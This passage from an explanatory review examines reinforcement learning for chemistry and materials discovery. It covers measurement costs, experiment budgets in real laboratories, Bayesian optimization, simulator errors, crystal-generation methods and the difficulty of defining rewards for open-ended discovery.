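The two GLM models were almost as reliable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they answered, but they often ran out of rounds first. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always answered and was wrong more than a third of the time. Ranking models by correct answers alone therefore doesn't separate the skill of choosing tests that settle the question quickly from the skill of knowing when the evidence is good enough.

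Agents that followed the laboratory's rules more often did not always identify more substances. About 80% of Kimi K3's operations followed the rules, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Kimi K3 identified fewer than half as many substances.

Cai and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. On average across the models, 42.5% were given before the model had enough evidence to identify the substance. Another 37.3% contradicted evidence the model had already received. Only 7.8% came from confusing closely related substances. The stronger models mostly answered too early, while the weaker ones more often misread their results.

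Raising the limit from 10 to 20 rounds improved the accuracy of three of the weaker models, but raising it again to 30 made little difference. Beyond a certain point, these models needed better tests and interpretation more than extra observations.

The simulated laboratory leaves out contamination, ageing reagents and drifting instruments, so real samples should be harder to identify. The comparison doesn't include the GPT-6 models that had already solved ARC-AGI-3, so the best current score may well be higher.

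### What a measurement costs

Every test in ChemDeduce uses one round, but real measurements vary widely in cost. A thermometer reading is almost free, while a detailed analysis may require an expensive instrument, a technician and a wait.

Some measurements also affect the experiment. Taking five 1-millilitre samples from a 10-millilitre reaction uses up half of it. If an analysis takes half an hour and the reaction continues in the meantime, the result is out of date, and the agent has to predict how the mixture has changed since. AlphaFlow's optical measurements avoided most of these problems.

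Chen and colleagues treat limited material, limited time and instrument scheduling as implicit costs that vary from action to action. An agent can account for these costs in two ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each measurement. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) does this in a formula for choosing the next experiment, which adds the expected usefulness of the result to the information it provides and subtracts cost and risk. Someone has to choose the weights, for instance by deciding how many grams of product an hour of instrument time is worth.

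The other way is to set a separate limit for each resource, which avoids converting them all to a common unit. *ChemWorld* tracks material, sample, instrument uses, process time and the number of operations separately. In a demonstration, an agent completed an experiment in 15 actions, using all four permitted measurements, 85% of its sample limit and 78% of its time limit. This shows that the accounting works, but one run is little evidence of how well agents use such a budget.

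### What a measurement is worth

A measurement is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does next. Take the reaction that is finished with probability 0.7, and suppose that the agent can stop now or continue heating. Continuing is useful if the reaction is unfinished, but it destroys some of the product if the reaction is complete:

| | Finished | Not finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
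| Reward for stopping | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for continuing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Without a measurement, stopping earns 0.7 on average. Continuing earns $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.55$, so the agent should stop. If a perfect measurement first reveals the state, the agent can always choose the better action, which earns

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.97$$

The measurement is therefore worth up to $0.97 - 0.70 = 0.27$. If it costs more than that, the agent should stop without looking.

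Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, give a general formula for this. For a measurement with price $c$ that reveals the state completely, and ignoring discounting, the net value is

$$\sum_s b(s)\left[\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_b)\right] - c$$

where $a_b$ is the action the agent would choose without looking. The bracket is what the agent loses in state $s$ because it doesn't know the state. In the example, $a_b$ is to stop. This loses nothing if the reaction is finished and 0.9 if it isn't, and $0.3 \times 0.9$ is again 0.27.

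A less reliable sensor is worth less. With the 90% sensor, the agent stops after a "finished" reading and continues after a "not finished" one. Its average reward is then

$$0.7\,(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4) + 0.3\,(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0) \approx 0.90$$

so the reading is worth about 0.20.

The same sensor can also be worth nothing. The agent should stop whenever the probability that the reaction is finished exceeds 0.6. If the agent is already 95% sure, a "not finished" reading lowers the probability only to 0.68, so it should stop whatever the reading is. A second reading after a first "finished" result is also useless, because a conflicting result would only return the probability to 0.7, still above the threshold. After a first "not finished" result, a second reading could change the decision and is worth about 0.04.

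These calculations require knowing the probabilities and rewards in advance. An RL agent has to learn the value of a measurement from experience, which it can do only if measuring is one of its actions.

### Giving the agent a choice

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, gave their agents this choice. At each step the agent chooses a pair $(a_t, m_t)$, in which $a_t$ is an ordinary action, such as adding heat, and $m_t$ determines whether it measures the next state. The aim is to maximise the costed return, which is the return minus the cost of the measurements:

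$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[ R(s_t, a_t) - C(m_t) \right]$$

Their first algorithm combines Q-learning with a table that counts how often each action has led from one state to another. If the agent doesn't measure, it uses the table to guess the new state. Early in training it measures often, and as the table improves it relies more on its guesses.

They tested the algorithm on a chain of states, two grid worlds and a small chemistry-inspired task called Junior Scientist. In this task the agent heats or cools a sealed container of ice, water and vapour until it reaches a target mixture, and then has to declare that it is done. After about 2,000 episodes the agent began to measure less, without needing more steps to finish. This was an easy case, because the measurement showed only how much energy had been added or removed, which an agent with memory could have worked out by adding up its own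 actions.

Krale and colleagues found a flaw in how the algorithm values measurement. It uses the same reward and next state whether or not the agent measures, then subtracts a penalty when the agent does. Measuring therefore always looks worse, and the trained agent never does it deliberately. That is fine if the agent can predict every result, but not if outcomes are partly random, because the algorithm leaves out the value of the better decision that a measurement makes possible.

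### Why Cartpole agents look every second step

*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) extended the framework to neural networks and standard algorithms, including PPO and a version of DQN. When the agent doesn't measure, it receives the last measured state again. A marker shows whether the information is new (1) or old (0).

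In their main test, Cartpole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. If each measurement costs 0.3, an agent that balances the pole perfectly and measures after every step has a costed return of $200 - 200 \times 0.3 = 140$. The trained agents reached about 170:

| Price of a measurement | Always measuring | Learned policy | Measuring every second step |
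| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 180 | 190.03 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 180.07 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 170.10 | 170 |

The learned results are medians over ten training runs and almost exactly match the calculated values in the last column. The agents learned to measure every second step at all three measurement penalties. They found this schedule themselves while learning to balance the pole, although a programmer could have written it by hand.

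The agents never skipped two measurements in a row because they had no memory. After one skipped measurement, the agent sees the old state with a 0 attached, and if it skips another, it sees the same thing. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way will then keep repeating its last action and skipping until the episode ends, so the agent has to measure immediately after a skip or not measure again in that episode.

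In Lunar Lander, a simulated Moon landing, the agent lost 0.2 points of reward for each measurement. It measured at every step at first, then at every second step, and stopped measuring near the landing zone.

Adding a recurrent network to DQN removed this limit. On Cartpole, the agent then needed only a few measurements per episode and got a higher costed return. But results varied widely between runs, which lowered its average performance on Lunar Lander and on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm.

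All three are control tasks, not chemistry. Their simple laws of motion make a single missing observation easy to fill in, and each measurement reveals the full state without error. The method also doubles the number of actions and doesn't transfer easily to continuous ones, such as heating and pouring at ChemGymRL's reaction bench. Bellinger and colleagues wrote that they were developing a simulated chemistry laboratory as a more realistic test. Three of them later worked on ChemGymRL, where the agent still faces no penalty for measuring.

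### Later methods

The 2021 agents received their reward at every step, even when they took no measurement. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn argue in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this is unrealistic, because an agent can't know how well it is doing without measuring. The objection applies to chemistry, where someone has to measure the yield to know the reward.

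The new agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before measuring again. It gets a small bonus for each step without a measurement and learns its score on the task only when it measures. On Cartpole, it skipped 1.27 measurements for each one it made, compared with 0.37 for an earlier method that stores recent measurements. On Acrobot, it skipped fewer than the earlier method but finished the task sooner. Repeating an action suits jobs such as stirring for another hour, but not procedures that need a different action at every step.

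*Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) uses a similar rule, under which an agent that doesn't look can't change its action. Such an agent is like a chemist who leaves a heater at the same setting overnight.

Krale and colleagues separate the choice of action from the choice to measure. Their agent first picks an action as if it will know the state afterwards, then uses the value formula to decide whether to measure. This is much faster than solving the full POMDP. They also prove that, if the agent knows how the task works, this shortcut loses at most the total cost of measuring at every step, so the guarantee is useful only when this cost is low. In their experiments, the method did better than both the 2020 algorithm and one that learns a model by measuring constantly before it starts planning.

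Gao and colleagues consider measurements that do harm later on, such as a health app's surveys about how a user is doing. The answers help the app choose when to send advice, but too many surveys can make the user lose interest. Similarly, taking a sample in a laboratory leaves less material for the next step. They also explain that an agent can stop measuring once it has learned the average reward, if only the reward is hidden. But if the state is hidden and changes partly by chance, the agent may have to keep measuring even when it knows the rules perfectly, just as a chemist who has run a reaction a hundred times may still need to test the next batch.

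Researchers have continued to generalise the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) studies tasks in which the agent's actions determine when it observes the state. *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control* (2026) adds a sensing cost to the usual costs in control engineering. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that learning when information is worth acquiring should be a basic ability of any agent with limited resources.

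*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a laboratory system that predicts the result of an expensive measurement from cheap ones, and orders the expensive one only if the prediction is too uncertain. The paper describes how to evaluate the system but doesn't yet report whether it saves money. Evidence that agents can learn when to measure still comes mainly from simulated tasks outside chemistry.

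### A submarine with two instruments

A laboratory has many instruments, and each reveals something different. *Dynamic programming with incomplete information to overcome navigational uncertainty* (Beeler, Bellinger and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a simulated submarine has to reach a target among islands. The agent has a chart of the islands but doesn't know the currents, which push the submarine off course.

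The agent can take two kinds of measurement, each of which carries a penalty. GPS gives the submarine's exact position, and comparing this with the expected position gives some information about the current. A current profiler gives the exact current at the submarine's location but doesn't reveal where that is. Between measurements, the agent becomes less certain of both the position and the current.

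The agent uses dynamic programming, rather than trial and error, to calculate the value of every position as if there were no currents. It then averages these values over the positions where the submarine might be. The penalty for hitting an island is 100, so even a small risk can justify a measurement. If the safest move still has a 2% chance of a crash, its expected penalty is at least 2, and a GPS reading with a penalty of 1 is worth considering.

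Beeler and colleagues found that accounting for uncertainty made submarine navigation safer than standard dynamic programming did, which treats the estimated position as the true one. Letting the agent choose when to measure also reduced measurement costs. They compare the problem to a chemical experiment, in which a chemist can record every step and still get a slightly different result each time. But the navigating agent starts with an accurate chart and a model of how its instruments behave, while a chemist exploring a new reaction has to learn much of the equivalent information along the way.

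### Games that hide information

Games can also hide a lot. In the strategy game StarCraft II, fog covers the parts of the map that the player's units can't see. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player finds potions without knowing what they do. POPGym, a collection of small tasks for testing agents' memory, includes Battleship, Minesweeper, and versions of Cartpole that hide the cart's position or speed.

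In some of these games, gathering information also uses up resources or carries risk. A StarCraft II player can send a unit to scout, but that unit then can't do other work. One of the game's three factions can reveal part of the map with a scan, which uses energy that could have brought in extra minerals. A NetHack player can identify a potion by drinking it, which uses it up, much as some chemical analyses destroy the sample. In Minesweeper, uncovering a square reveals information but can end the game.

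Chemistry is therefore not the only field where an agent must give something up to get information. In these games, the rules make the player give up time, resources or safety, but the player still sees the current screen or board after every move without giving up anything. The Atari benchmark does the same. To study measurement costs in the Atari game Pong, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn had to add a reward for not looking.

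RL can also succeed in games with hidden information. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019. During training, its developers gave both players' information to the part of the system that estimated the chance of winning, which was possible because the game software tracks the full state. Developers can do the same in a simulated laboratory, but not with a real flask, because no instrument records its full state.

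Agents in games can also learn what information is worth by comparing the results of many games played with and without scouting. In a real laboratory, the measurements and experiments needed for that comparison would cost money.

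## How many experiments can an agent afford?

Each laboratory experiment requires someone to supply the materials, run the equipment, take the measurement and clean up afterwards, and an RL agent may need thousands or millions of attempts. Of the resources this uses, time is the easiest to compare between games and laboratories.

### What a million steps would take

In 2026, teams from National Taiwan University, UCLA and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reported an automated search for catalysts that help produce hydrogen from water. Their machine mixed dissolved ingredients, deposited them on an electrode as a thin film, tested the film and cleaned the electrode for the next recipe. It tested about 1,200 recipes in roughly 3,000 hours, or 2.5 hours per recipe, according to Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery* (2026).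 The teams estimate that the same work would take at least 600 days by hand.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum needed only about 97 seconds to test each material because they had made the materials beforehand. They coated three plates with gold, iridium and rhodium in proportions that changed gradually across the surface. A robot then touched 966 areas with a droplet at the tip of a glass capillary and measured how well each area produced hydrogen. *Autonomous scanning electrochemical cell microscopy enables rapid exploration* (2026) reports that one capillary lasted for all 966 areas. The measurements took about 26 hours, according to Котов's Russian news report *В Бохуме научили робота быстрее искать катализаторы для получения водорода* (2026).

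Another way to save time is to run many experiments side by side. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob et al., 2026) describes a lab at Argonne National Laboratory where researchers could follow 768 small samples per week.

| One step | Time per step | Steps used | Time for a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari decision, full budget | 0.67 ms | 50 million | 11 minutes |
| Atari decision, Atari 100k | 0.67 ms | 100,000 | 11 minutes |
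| ChemGymRL reaction-bench action | 0.87 ms | 1 million | 15 minutes |
| DFT band gap in CrystalGym | 20 s | 10,000 or more in one test | 230 days |
| Laboratory operation lasting one minute | 1 min | (hypothetical) | 1.9 years |
| Bochum measurement | 97 s | 966 | 3.1 years |
| Argonne sample | 13 min | 768 per week | 25 years |
| Catalyst recipe | 2.5 h | 1,200 | 285 years |

The Atari rows are based on an emulator running at full speed and one decision every four frames. The times for games and ChemGymRL exclude the computing time for learning. CrystalGym's 20 seconds applies to cells of up to eight atoms. The computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms once a cell is large, so a cell ten times the size could take hours.

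The steps in the table differ in size. An action in ChemGymRL is a small part of an experiment, whereas a catalyst recipe is a complete experiment. A million ChemGymRL actions make up 50,000 experiments, which would take the catalyst machine about 14 years. This is a fairer estimate than 285 years, but it is still far too long.

Researchers who work on games also repeat the whole training process to check that a result isn't luck. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reports five runs of 200 million frames for each game. Running the 3,000-hour catalyst search five times would take 1.7 years.

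### Costs that a game doesn't have

Fifty thousand experiments of 10 millilitres each would use 500 litres of chemicals, which a lab must buy and dispose of. AlphaFlow's 10-microlitre droplets would reduce this to half a litre. Miniaturisation therefore helps a great deal, as long as the small-scale results also hold in a larger vessel.

Resetting an experiment is also harder than restarting a game. In the catalyst search, the machine had to clean its electrode after every test. If cleaning leaves a residue, the next result depends partly on the previous recipe, and the episodes are no longer independent. The simulator *ChemWorld* avoids this problem. If an operation fails, the software restores the previous state, including the random-number generator, so the failure doesn't change the noise in later measurements. The failed attempt can still use up some of the agent's resources.

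At A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test materials from powders. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the work, and the robots can't always recover by themselves. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a graduate student then gets an alert at night, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras.

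Instruments also drift. If a sensor's readings fell by 1% per week, the same catalyst would appear about 17% worse after 3,000 hours, or about 18 weeks. An algorithm such as DQN, which trains on stored experience, would then be using old and new readings that differ even for the same catalyst. Repeating a reference recipe every tenth experiment would reveal the drift but use 120 of the 1,200 experiments.

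Exploration can also be dangerous. An agent that can add both sodium and water to a flask will eventually combine them unless something prevents it. If one exploratory action in 10,000 caused an accident, a million actions would cause about 100 accidents, and 1,200 actions would carry an 11% chance of at least one. A penalty in the reward doesn't prevent the first accident, because the agent learns about the penalty by having the accident. Laboratories therefore need equipment that blocks certain actions. Someone has to know the dangers in advance to set these limits, and a limit that is too strict may rule out the best procedure.

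### What held up the Argonne laboratory

Robertson and colleagues wanted to automate the search for better solvents for flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of dissolved molecules. A good solvent keeps the charged molecules intact for a long time, so better solvents take longer to evaluate, which is an awkward problem for any learning algorithm.

Their most reliable instrument took four months for 15 combinations. Nuclear magnetic resonance was faster, but its overlapping peaks needed too much human interpretation. They also tried gas chromatography, in which a needle pierces the seal of each vial to take a sample. Air leaked in through the holes and spoiled the samples, so they had to prepare fresh ones in batches, and made 500 injections over 50 days.

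They finally chose plate readers, which measure the colour of hundreds of tiny samples at once. The solutions lose their colour as the charged molecules decay. But air seeping through the plates' sealing film also bleached the samples, until the team moved the equipment into a nitrogen-filled box. Some solvents dissolved the plastic plates, condensation on the seals distorted the spectra, and a misaligned robot once picked up a whole plate with its pipette.

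Several of these faults would have given an agent a false reward. For example, a leaking seal makes a good solvent look unstable, so the agent would learn to avoid that solvent. An engineer who finds such a fault in a game can fix the code and retrain, but this team would have had to repeat weeks of experiments.

Even after these repairs, the work depended on people. The team had to remove dissolved air from all of the roughly 150 chemicals by hand and order more than half of them, often from small suppliers. Obtaining the chemicals became the main limit on the number of experiments. The algorithm that chose the solvents was only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial, and this advantage shrank as the untested solvents ran out. Robertson and colleagues eventually stopped because further discoveries took too much effort, although they were still finding some promising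 systems.

### One step of Bayesian optimization

With so few experiments available, an algorithm has to learn as much as possible from each one. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 111 publications on self-driving laboratories. About 40% of them measured how much the algorithm had helped, and almost all of these used Bayesian optimization. The review cites one study that used RL.

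Suppose a chemist wants to find the best temperature for a reaction between 20 and 120 °C. Two tests have given yields of 50% at 40 °C and 70% at 80 °C. A common statistical model for this job, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. Let it start by expecting a yield of 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and let the correlation between two temperatures $d$ degrees apart be

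$$e^{-d^2/(2 \times 20^2)}$$

The result at 80 °C was 20 points higher than expected, and its correlation with the result at 100 °C is 0.61. The model therefore raises its prediction for 100 °C by about $0.61 \times 20$, or 12 points, to 62%. The uncertainty falls from 20 points to about 16.

The algorithm now needs a rule for choosing the next test. One popular rule is to choose the temperature with the highest expected improvement over the best yield so far, $y^*$. If the model predicts a yield of $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected improvement is

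$$\text{EI} = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. For four possible temperatures, this gives:

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 °C | 61% | 12 | 1.5 |
| 90 °C | 68% | 9 | 2.7 |
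| 100 °C | 62% | 16 | 3.2 |
| 120 °C | 53% | 20 | 2.1 |

The chemist should test 100 °C, even though the model predicts a higher yield at 90 °C, because the prediction for 100 °C is less certain and the actual yield could exceed it by more. If the yield is only 60%, the model's predictions for high temperatures fall, and the best next test is between 65 and 70 °C.

All of this takes a computer well under a second. The method can make a sensible choice after two experiments, whereas PPO in ChemGymRL needed 2,560 steps for each policy update.

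Researchers measure the benefit with the acceleration factor. This is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. Random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a recipe in the best 1%, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. The median acceleration factor in the review is 6, which would reduce this to about 12 experiments. Argonne's factor of 2 to 3 is well below the median.

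Adesiji and colleagues also found that the improvement over the reference method is largest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The catalyst search had 12 variables (the concentrations of ten ingredients, the voltage and the deposition time), so by this rule the improvement would be largest after 120 to 240 experiments. After about 600 initial tests, the teams ran five searches of 120 tests each, using half the tests to explore broadly and half to refine the best region.

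The algorithm was related to Bayesian optimization and assumed that performance near a good recipe follows a quadratic surface. A quadratic function of 12 variables has only 91 coefficients, so a few hundred experiments can reveal a lot about them. Testing every combination of just three values per variable would take 531,441 experiments, or about 150 years.

### When a fixed recipe is enough

All 12 settings in the catalyst search are fixed before the machine starts on a recipe. In general, a procedure can be written as a list of settings, even if it has many steps, as long as nothing the chemist could observe along the way would change the next step. For example, "Heat for an hour, add C, then heat for two more hours" is a list of two times and an ingredient.

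The two-stage reaction in ChemGymRL doesn't need a policy that responds to observations, as long as the target stays the same. The simulated reaction runs the same way every time, so the best moment to add the third reactant never changes. RL's advantage there is that one trained policy can handle several targets.

Responding to observations becomes valuable when batches differ. Suppose that half of all batches react quickly and half slowly, and that the chemist can stop the reaction after one hour or three:

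| | Fast batch | Slow batch | Average yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stop after 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Always stop after 3 hours | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Test after 1 hour, then decide | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Bayesian optimization over the stopping time would choose three hours, for a yield of 75%. More experiments wouldn't improve this, because no fixed time suits both kinds of batch. A policy that tests the mixture before deciding when to stop would raise the yield by 15 percentage points, before accounting for the test itself.

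But this doesn't always require RL. A chemist who suspects that batches differ can write the rule "stop when the absorption falls below $x$" and use Bayesian optimization to find $x$. RL is more useful when there are many such decisions and nobody knows what form the rule should take.

Few studies directly compare RL with Bayesian optimization. In the AlphaFlow simulation, RL outperformed Bayesian optimization, which had only 100 experiments to optimize 40 variables. At 10 to 20 experiments per variable, Bayesian optimization would have needed 400 to 800, so more experiments might have narrowed the gap.

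### Learning Atari in two hours

Atari 100k tests whether RL itself can learn from fewer attempts by limiting agents to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Many of the agents learn a model of the game from this experience and then train on play simulated by that model.

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares eight agents. Six average above the human level, the highest at 146%, but a few very high scores pull up these averages. The highest median is only 58%, so even the agent with that median stays below about 58% of the human score in half the games. EfficientZero V2, which searches ahead before every move, did better still and held the record when the paper appeared in July 2025. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that by February 2026 a single model for all the games averaged 110.4%.

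Agents still struggle with rare rewards on this budget. In the game Private Eye, the human reference score is 69,571. The best of the eight agents scored 7,781, and most of the others scored around 100.

These agents use more computing time so that they need less experience. On one graphics card, three of them took 17, 27 and 75 hours to learn Breakout from less than two hours of play. This trade would suit a laboratory well, since 75 hours of computing costs much less than months of experiments.

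But even 100,000 decisions are too many for most laboratories. They would take 69 days at one minute each, and 28.5 years at the catalyst machine's speed. The 1,200 recipes are 1.2% of the Atari 100k budget.

Choosing the algorithm is another problem. *NASDAQ* compares its own agent with the third version of Dreamer, and which one scores higher depends on the game. Dreamer scored 398 in Bank Heist, against 35 for the other agent, but in Breakout it scored 10 against 17. A games researcher can try both, but a laboratory that can do only one training run has to guess which will work better.

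Laboratory data are also likely to be noisier than game data. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), for instance, trains on Atari 100k without sticky actions, so the emulator carries out every command as given.

### Practising in a simulator

A simulator such as ChemGymRL can supply the missing attempts. The difficulty is that the agent learns the simulator's chemistry, including its errors.

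A small error in a simulator can spoil a procedure learned there. If a simulator gets a reaction's speed right at 300 kelvin but sets the activation energy at 55 kilojoules per mole instead of 50, heating to 350 kelvin makes the simulated reaction about 23 times as fast, while the real one becomes only about 17 times as fast. In a two-stage reaction like ChemGymRL's, an agent that learned in this simulator to add the third reactant at a fixed time would add it about 25% too early in the real reaction.

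Training also tends to select for such errors. An agent that tries 50,000 procedures and keeps the best will favour those whose yields the simulator overestimates. More training in the same simulator can make this worse.

One remedy is to vary the uncertain numbers between episodes, so that no single timing works and the agent has to respond to what it observes. The policy may then do slightly worse in any particular version of the simulation but work better on the real reaction. ChemWorld would suit such tests because its hidden laws are adjustable, but its developers have not yet tested whether skills learned there carry over to a physical laboratory.

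Real experiments can also correct the simulator as the work proceeds. AlphaFlow did something close to this by updating its predictive models after every injection. The approach works best when the real system produces many cheap measurements, which is also when a simulator is least necessary.

### MatInvent

An agent needs fewer trials if it can already produce reasonable candidates. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to crystals in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*. Their system, MatInvent, starts with Microsoft's MatterGen, a diffusion model already trained on a large collection of crystals. MatterGen turns random noise into a crystal through a series of small corrections.

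MatInvent treats each correction as an action and the finished crystal's property as the source of the reward. It then improves the model in rounds:

1. The model generates a batch of crystals.
2. A fast machine-learned simulation lets each crystal relax into its natural shape and estimates its stability.
3. A filter removes unstable crystals, duplicates and known materials.
4. A slower calculation, such as DFT, scores a random sample of what remains.
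5. The best-scoring crystals serve as training examples for the next round.

MatInvent uses a penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its initial state. It also reuses good crystals from earlier rounds and lowers the reward when the model generates them again.

In the tasks that used DFT, each round needed only 16 property calculations. Most of the single-property tasks, including one with a target band gap of 3 eV, reached their target within 60 rounds, or about 1,000 evaluations. CrystalGym's agents had great difficulty with band gaps, but they started without any knowledge of crystals and sent every completed crystal to DFT.

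Chen, Guo and colleagues compared MatInvent with MatterGen's own method for generating crystals with a target property, which trains on crystals whose properties are known. For band gap, MatInvent used 1,600 DFT calculations and MatterGen's method used 42,000. For magnetic density, MatInvent again used 1,600, while MatterGen's method used 605,000, or 378 times as many. With 250 further calculations to check the results, MatInvent's model produced 43 suitable crystals with the right band gap and MatterGen's produced 11. The results for magnetic density were much closer, with 27 suitable crystals from MatInvent's model and 23 from MatterGen's.

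MatInvent's advantage in the number of calculations is smaller for someone with many targets. MatterGen's method learns how crystals vary across the whole range of band gaps, so a user can request a different value without new training. MatInvent has to train again for each value, using 1,600 calculations each time, so after about 26 different band gaps it would have used as many calculations as MatterGen. The count also leaves out the work that went into the original collection of crystals.

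The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations* (Papageorgiou, 2026) notes that the proposed crystals still need laboratory testing. MatInvent therefore shows that RL can work with about a thousand evaluations when it starts from a good generator and the evaluations run on a computer.

### Fifty chances to find a material

*MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with an even smaller budget. Each task specifies three, four or five metals and the known compounds they form. The agent proposes crystals made of these metals and can have up to 50 evaluated. It sees the energy of each before proposing the next.

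A crystal counts as a discovery if it is new and sufficiently stable. It will tend to break down if a mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The difference between the two energies is the crystal's energy above the convex hull, a surface through the lowest energies available at every composition. MADE normally treats a crystal as stable enough if this difference is at most 0.1 eV per atom. To keep the benchmark fast, MADE calculates energies with a machine-learned model called Orb-v3 instead of DFT.

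The results below are averages over 30 sets of metals, with five attempts at each. Chemeleon is a generator trained on known crystals.

| Method | Discoveries from 50 evaluations | Acceleration factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atoms placed at random | about 6 | 1.0 |
| Chemeleon alone | about 10 | 1.7 |
| Chemeleon, with a language model choosing the composition | about 13 | 3.9 |
| Chemeleon, with a cheaper energy model ranking the candidates | about 20 | 6.4 |
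| Language model in control of all these tools | about 20 | 5.4 |

Rewards are not rare in this benchmark, since even random placement succeeds in about one attempt out of eight. The largest single gain came from ranking 1,024 candidates with an energy model that needs less compute before using an evaluation. These ranking calculations don't count toward the evaluation limit. Leaving them out is realistic when an evaluation represents days of laboratory work, but less so when it represents a short calculation.

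The ranking became less useful when Malik and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.01 eV per atom. An error of 0.03 eV rarely changes whether a composition falls within a limit of 0.1, but it can easily do so if the limit is 0.01. Choosing compositions based on earlier results was less affected by the lower limit, and its advantage also grew as the number of metals rose from three to five. None of the methods in the table learned its strategy through RL, although the benchmark's format would allow it.

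*Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) used MADE to test whether an agent could make do with fewer resource-intensive evaluations by using their results to correct a lightweight model during the search. With 32 of these evaluations, the method made 82% and 67% as many discoveries as two comparison systems that used 300. But the researchers counted these discoveries by evaluating every proposal after the search ended. In a laboratory, the search would have produced a longer list of promising candidates, and researchers would still have to pay for tests to confirm which ones were real discoveries.

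## What counts as success when the goal is open-ended?

A calculation can estimate whether a crystal is stable, but someone also has to decide what counts as new and useful before calling it a discovery. A game's designers define success when they write the scoring rules, while chemists who want to train an agent have to write their own rules, which gets harder as the goal becomes less specific.

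### From a named compound to a useful discovery

| Goal | Example | What the reward has to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a named compound | Dodecane | Its amount and purity |
| Reach a property value | A crystal with a band gap of 1.12 eV | The property, and every other requirement the user has |
| Find something new and useful | A better insulator for computer chips | Novelty, stability, usefulness and whether anyone can make it |

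If the target is dodecane, everyone agrees on what the agent should make, although measuring it may be difficult.

CrystalGym's reward for a band gap depends only on how far the computed value is from the target. Many crystals could earn the full reward, including some that are unstable, poisonous or too expensive to use. A user who wants to avoid these has to add a term to the reward for each requirement and choose its weight.

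Even the list of terms in a reward for discovery is uncertain. A crystal may be missing from one database and present in another, and its best use may become clear only years later. The terms are also hard to combine. Suppose a crystal scores 1 or 0 for each of novelty, stability, usefulness and ease of manufacture. If the reward is the product of the four scores, a crystal that fails one test gets 0, the same as one that fails all four, so rewards become very rare. If the reward is the sum, an agent can get 2 points per crystal from the two easiest tests and never attempt the others.

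Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* shows how much a stricter test can change the result. The company asks language models to search for new materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, which chip makers could use between the stacked layers of a chip. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 4.0 materials per run that passed the computational tests, but only one of its materials had a plausible synthesis route. The other six models averaged 1.3 to 3.4 per run, and none of their materials had such a route.

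### Products that nobody listed

In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a cylinder of gas that he wanted to turn into a refrigerant and found a white solid inside, now known as Teflon. An agent rewarded only for making refrigerant would have received no reward for this discovery.

Reactions that chemists have long known can also surprise them. The Biginelli reaction dates from 1891 and normally produces dihydropyrimidinones, a family of ring-shaped molecules. *Chemical Robots Find Hidden Reactivity in a Century-Old Reaction* (Nandi, 2026) describes how robots ran the reaction under a wide range of conditions and found a region where the ingredients combine into much larger molecules with several joined rings. An agent trained to maximise the yield of the usual product would have learned to avoid that region.

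The agent's list of possible substances is a difficulty as well as its reward. In a real flask, unlike in ChemGymRL, a substance can form that isn't on the list, and the agent has no way to represent it. A belief state doesn't solve this problem. If the agent gives an unlisted product a probability of 0, Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the likelihood of each observation, so the probability stays at 0.

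The agent can instead reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose that it reserves 2%, and that a strange spectrum has a likelihood of 0.001 if the flask contains only listed substances and 0.2 if it contains something else. After the measurement, the probability of an unlisted substance is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.80$$

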